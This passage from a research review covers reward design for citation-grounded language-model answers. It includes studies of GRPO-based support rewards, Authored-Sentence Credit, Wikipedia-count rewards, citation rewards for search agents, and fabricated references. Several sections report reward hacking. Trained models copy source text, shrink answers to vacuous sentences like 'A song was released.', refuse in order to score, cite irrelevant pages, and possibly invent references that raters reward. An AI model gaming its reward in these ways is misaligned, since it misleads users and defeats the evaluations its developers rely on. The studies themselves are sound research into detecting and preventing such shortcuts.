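where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first answer more likely, makes the last one less likely and leaves the middle two alone. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the question.

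Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unsupported sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Most versions also include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made before training.

### Separate rewards for sentences and citations

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made the rewards more specific. It used PPO, an older algorithm in which a second model estimates the expected reward, so no group of answers is needed. The model received a reward at the end of each answer for the expected facts it contained, at the last word of each sentence if the cited passages supported that sentence, and at the closing bracket of each citation if the citation was useful. Failures brought equal penalties.

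The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. They then used *rejection sampling*, in which the model generates several continuations, the one with the highest rewards is selected, and the model is trained on the result. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning. The table compares this procedure with a version that uses one combined reward per answer.

| Version | ASQA: correct | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: correct | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
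|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 13.5% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama, imitation only | 35.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Llama, combined reward | 37.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Llama, separate rewards | 40.1% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Separate rewards worked better than a combined one, but rejection sampling seems to account for most of the gain. On ELI5, rejection sampling alone raised recall by 9 points, while reinforcement learning alone raised it by less than 2. As with AGREE, the gains may be overstated because TRUE was used both to reward the citations in training and to score them in evaluation.

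When Huang and colleagues dropped some of the rewards, the model did worse on what those rewards had measured. With only the correctness reward, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%, while correctness rose by one point. With only the citation rewards, the share of expected answers found on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

They also noticed that the trained model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages, but they did not measure how much of the improvement came from copying.

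### Why a support reward favors copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, did measure it. Their reward $R$ is the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepts. They call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words taken directly from the passages, and *authored* otherwise.

Take an answer with $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones, so it accepts $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$ sentences in total. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the copied share, gives

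$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a).$$

If copied sentences pass more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises as the model copies more. Suppose 95% of copied sentences pass and 80% of the model's own do. With 40% of the answer copied, the reward is $0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.86$. With 70% copied, it is $0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.905$, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

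Copied sentences pass the checker more often. On ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels in RAGTruth show a similar pattern, with errors in 12.2% of sentences written in the model's own words and 1.9% of copied ones, so checker bias alone doesn't explain the gap. Accepting a copied sentence is usually correct, but it is little evidence that the model can explain a source accurately in its own words or that the sentence answers the question.

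### Closing one shortcut and opening another

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with plain GRPO. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but the answers got much worse. The share of words copied nearly doubled, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. *Exact match*, the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. By the end, 81% of answers had no authored sentence, even though the model was prompted to use its own words.

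The table shows the results on ASQA, including results for three attempts to prevent this. A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it given only the question. For example, it would accept "The song was released" for a question about a song.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
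| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The researchers tested only one penalty strength, but they argue that no other would work. The penalty limits all changes, so a stronger one would reduce the improvement as well as the shortcut.

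The copying penalty had a stronger effect than intended. For this model, it lowered the reward for a fully copied answer by only 0.071 points, an amount chosen to cancel the advantage of copied sentences. But GRPO compares answers within a group, so when all the answers have the same support score, even a tiny penalty determines which of them become more likely. That may be why the model almost stopped copying and refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. The checker seems to have accepted most of these refusals as supported sentences. Across all the models and question sets tested, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

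DPO, the preference method described earlier, also increased copying, though less than plain GRPO did. It did so even when the two answers in each training pair contained nearly equal amounts of copied text.

Training led Llama-3.1-8B to a different shortcut. It reached a reward of 99.8 with answers averaging under eight words, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer tracking only reward and copying would have thought the training had gone very well, but its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

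### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores sentences individually. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- *Copying:* less than half of its words come from copied runs of five or more words.
- *Vacuity:* the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- *Support:* the checker accepts it from the passages.

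For a sentence that passes all three, the credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The credit is 0 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.58 at 0.75 and 1 at certainty. A sentence that fails any test gets 0.

ASC also pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and computes each sentence's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of their credits. Suppose the model writes two answers of three sentences each. In both answers, two sentences pass every test. The third is copied in Answer 1 and unsupported in Answer 2. The plain support rewards are 1 for Answer 1 and 2/3 for Answer 2. If each passing sentence earns full credit, the advantages are as follows.

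| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, two passing sentences | +1 | +0.7 |
| Answer 1, copied sentence | +1 | −1.4 |
| Answer 2, two passing sentences | −1 | +0.7 |
| Answer 2, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.4 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in answer 2 less likely. ASC treats all four good sentences alike. Under ASC, a sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in the group, and that advantage is negative whenever any sentence earns credit.

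#### Results on four models

The researchers trained four open-weight models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two sets and three others. Gemma 4 31B, which was not used in training, judged the authored sentences. The table shows results averaged over the five question sets and includes a simpler method that also compares sentences but gives credit only for support.

| Model | Unsupported authored sentences: untrained | Support-only credit | ASC | Supported authored sentences per answer: untrained | Support-only credit | ASC |
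|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%. The models wrote more supported sentences of their own, copied less, wrote fewer vacuous sentences and refused less often. Exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its original level.

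The support-only method had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than three points, or if answers shrink by more than 15%. The support-only method often just exceeds these limits, with a median increase in copying of 3.8 points. Under their rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 cases. With a limit of ten points instead of three, it has the lowest in only 8. The amount of supported text the models write is therefore stronger evidence for ASC than the error rate.

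Human annotators, who did not know which model wrote which text, found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. The share of unsupported sentences fell by a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%. On the same question set, Gemma's judgments showed a 38% fall for this model, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and the rest were ties. That difference could be due to chance, and two language models used as judges rated the answers about equal.

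Each test seems to matter. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words instead of 22%. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Most of these comparisons use a single training run for each variant.

#### What ASC leaves out

The copying test matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The models did not seem to exploit this, since trained models wrote fewer near-copies than untrained ones in 17 of the 20 cases.

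A more serious weakness is that ASC gives no credit for a justified refusal. After ASC training, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Across the four models, Gemma judged that the passages lacked the answer for 85% of the questions the untrained models refused. The ASC models answered most of these questions anyway, and Gemma usually rated the refusal higher. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training on when to refuse, such as Trust-Align.

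The prompt also told the models not to write citation markers, so the study shows whether the passages as a whole support a sentence, but not whether a model trained this way would cite the right passage. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

### Rewards from word counts

When a model answers from memory, there are no passages to copy from or check against. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on Wikipedia instead. Its method, CorVer, uses a small model to extract a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Philadelphia Flyers" and "Stanley Cup". A program then counts how often the words of both appear near each other in Wikipedia.

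A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero and 0.1 if it is 1 to 4. It neither gains nor loses points for a count of 5 to 19, and gains 0.1 for 20 or more. The response also earns 2 points for a correct final answer and loses 1 for a wrong answer or a refusal. GRPO combines these with a reward for following the required format.

A count cannot show whether a sentence is true, because "the Flyers won the Stanley Cup" and "the Flyers lost the Stanley Cup" get the same count. It is closer to a measure of topical relevance than of support. Still, in a sample of 700 sentences that the researchers checked by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

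The models answered questions from five sets without access to Wikipedia. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.4% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 34.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 42.4% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the other rewards alone raised average accuracy by about 2 points, and adding the counts raised it by another 5. Training took under two hours on average on two Qwen models. Four methods that use language models or entailment models as checkers took 10 to 19 hours, though the amount of training differed.

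The result may depend heavily on small choices. Counting every subject–object pair in a sentence instead of only the first lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4.9 points, and so did a stricter check that included the verb. The counts had added 6.6 points on that set. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may explain part of these differences.

The accuracy scores also count a refusal as an error. CorVer's reward penalizes refusals and wrong answers equally, so guessing is always better than refusing, as it is on most benchmarks. KnowRL, one of the four other methods, gives a refusal 1 point, so guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. After longer training with KnowRL, Qwen3-4B refused 66% of the questions. Some of CorVer's advantage over KnowRL therefore reflects how often the models answer.

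The reward can give points to false statements. One response said the Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 final by winning game 5 on May 19, but the deciding game was game 6, on May 27. The sentence still earned 0.1 points because the program looked up only "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", not the date or the game number. True facts about obscure subjects can also lose points because few pages mention them. Llama-3.1-8B also began to miss some questions it had previously answered correctly, sometimes because its answers drifted into familiar background information.

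CorVer also doesn't clearly reduce the number of false statements in responses. In the reasoning that Llama-3.2-3B wrote for 1,000 questions, an automatic checker found 1,292 supported facts before training and 1,443 after. The number of unsupported facts hardly changed, going from 251 to 255. CorVer adds correct detail, but it doesn't produce references that readers can check.

### Citation rewards for search agents

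Search agents usually learn from a reward for a correct final answer, which they can get without checking every part of the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for cited evidence.

Suppose a question asks which island has a ferry whose operator was founded by a former naval captain. A language model first splits it into statements with blanks: a certain ferry serves the island, a certain company operates the ferry, and a certain captain founded the company. A statement counts only if:

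1. the agent's response names everything needed to fill its blanks,
2. the cited pages support the completed statement, and
3. other supported statements link it to the final answer.

The third condition stops an agent from citing a page about an unrelated company that a naval captain founded. A limit of 20 cited pages stops it from citing everything it finds. A correct answer gets a reward of $0.7 + 0.3r$, where $r$ is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share in the group. A wrong answer gets a reward of zero.

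Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The table covers questions that every version of the larger agent answered correctly, with an average of 10.1 statements each.

| Training of the 30B agent | Pages cited | Statements with blanks filled | Also supported | Also linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
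| Then reward for answers and citations | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The reward for correct answers made the agent's evidence worse, and the citation reward more than reversed that decline. But the best agent fully documented only about half of the statements behind its correct answers. The judge pools all the cited pages, so an agent can earn the reward without putting each citation next to the right claim.

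The citation reward improved accuracy too. With room for 128,000 tokens, the two agents scored 8 and 6 points higher on average across four benchmarks than agents rewarded for correct answers alone. But when the smaller agent could also earn the citation reward for wrong answers, its score on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. Removing the third condition instead lowered the score to 15.1%, and agents learned to satisfy isolated statements with irrelevant findings. People agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions about statements, but they checked only ten of the agent's runs.

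Other recent rewards have a similar purpose. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with 20% of the reward for citation quality and 50% for covering a list of required points. A report with useless citations could still earn 80% of the maximum reward. *EG-GRPO* (2026) rewards individual search steps for finding new evidence, and *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) reports that rewarding newly cited items led agents to cite more of what they had found.

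*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a published paper and rewards it for finding the work its author cited. This reward requires no checker, but it penalizes the model for finding a different paper that supports the passage equally well. It also rewards the model for repeating an author's mistaken citation.

### Whether ordinary training rewards fake references

Most released models have been trained with rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. If the raters don't look up references, an invented one may be rewarded as much as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in twelve open-weight *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for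 obscure ones and a third for works that do not exist.

The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before this later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the trained checkpoints than in the untrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations. It ranked the trained checkpoints' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

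These results fit the idea that training rewards fake references, but Naboulsi had expected fabrication to rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not, even with three more checkpoints added. The fabrication rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge's web search got worse during the study and failed to confirm some real works.

Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to provide sources whenever a user asks would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same model under different rewards, as Pham and colleagues did for copying. One reward would check whether each reference exists, and the other would not.
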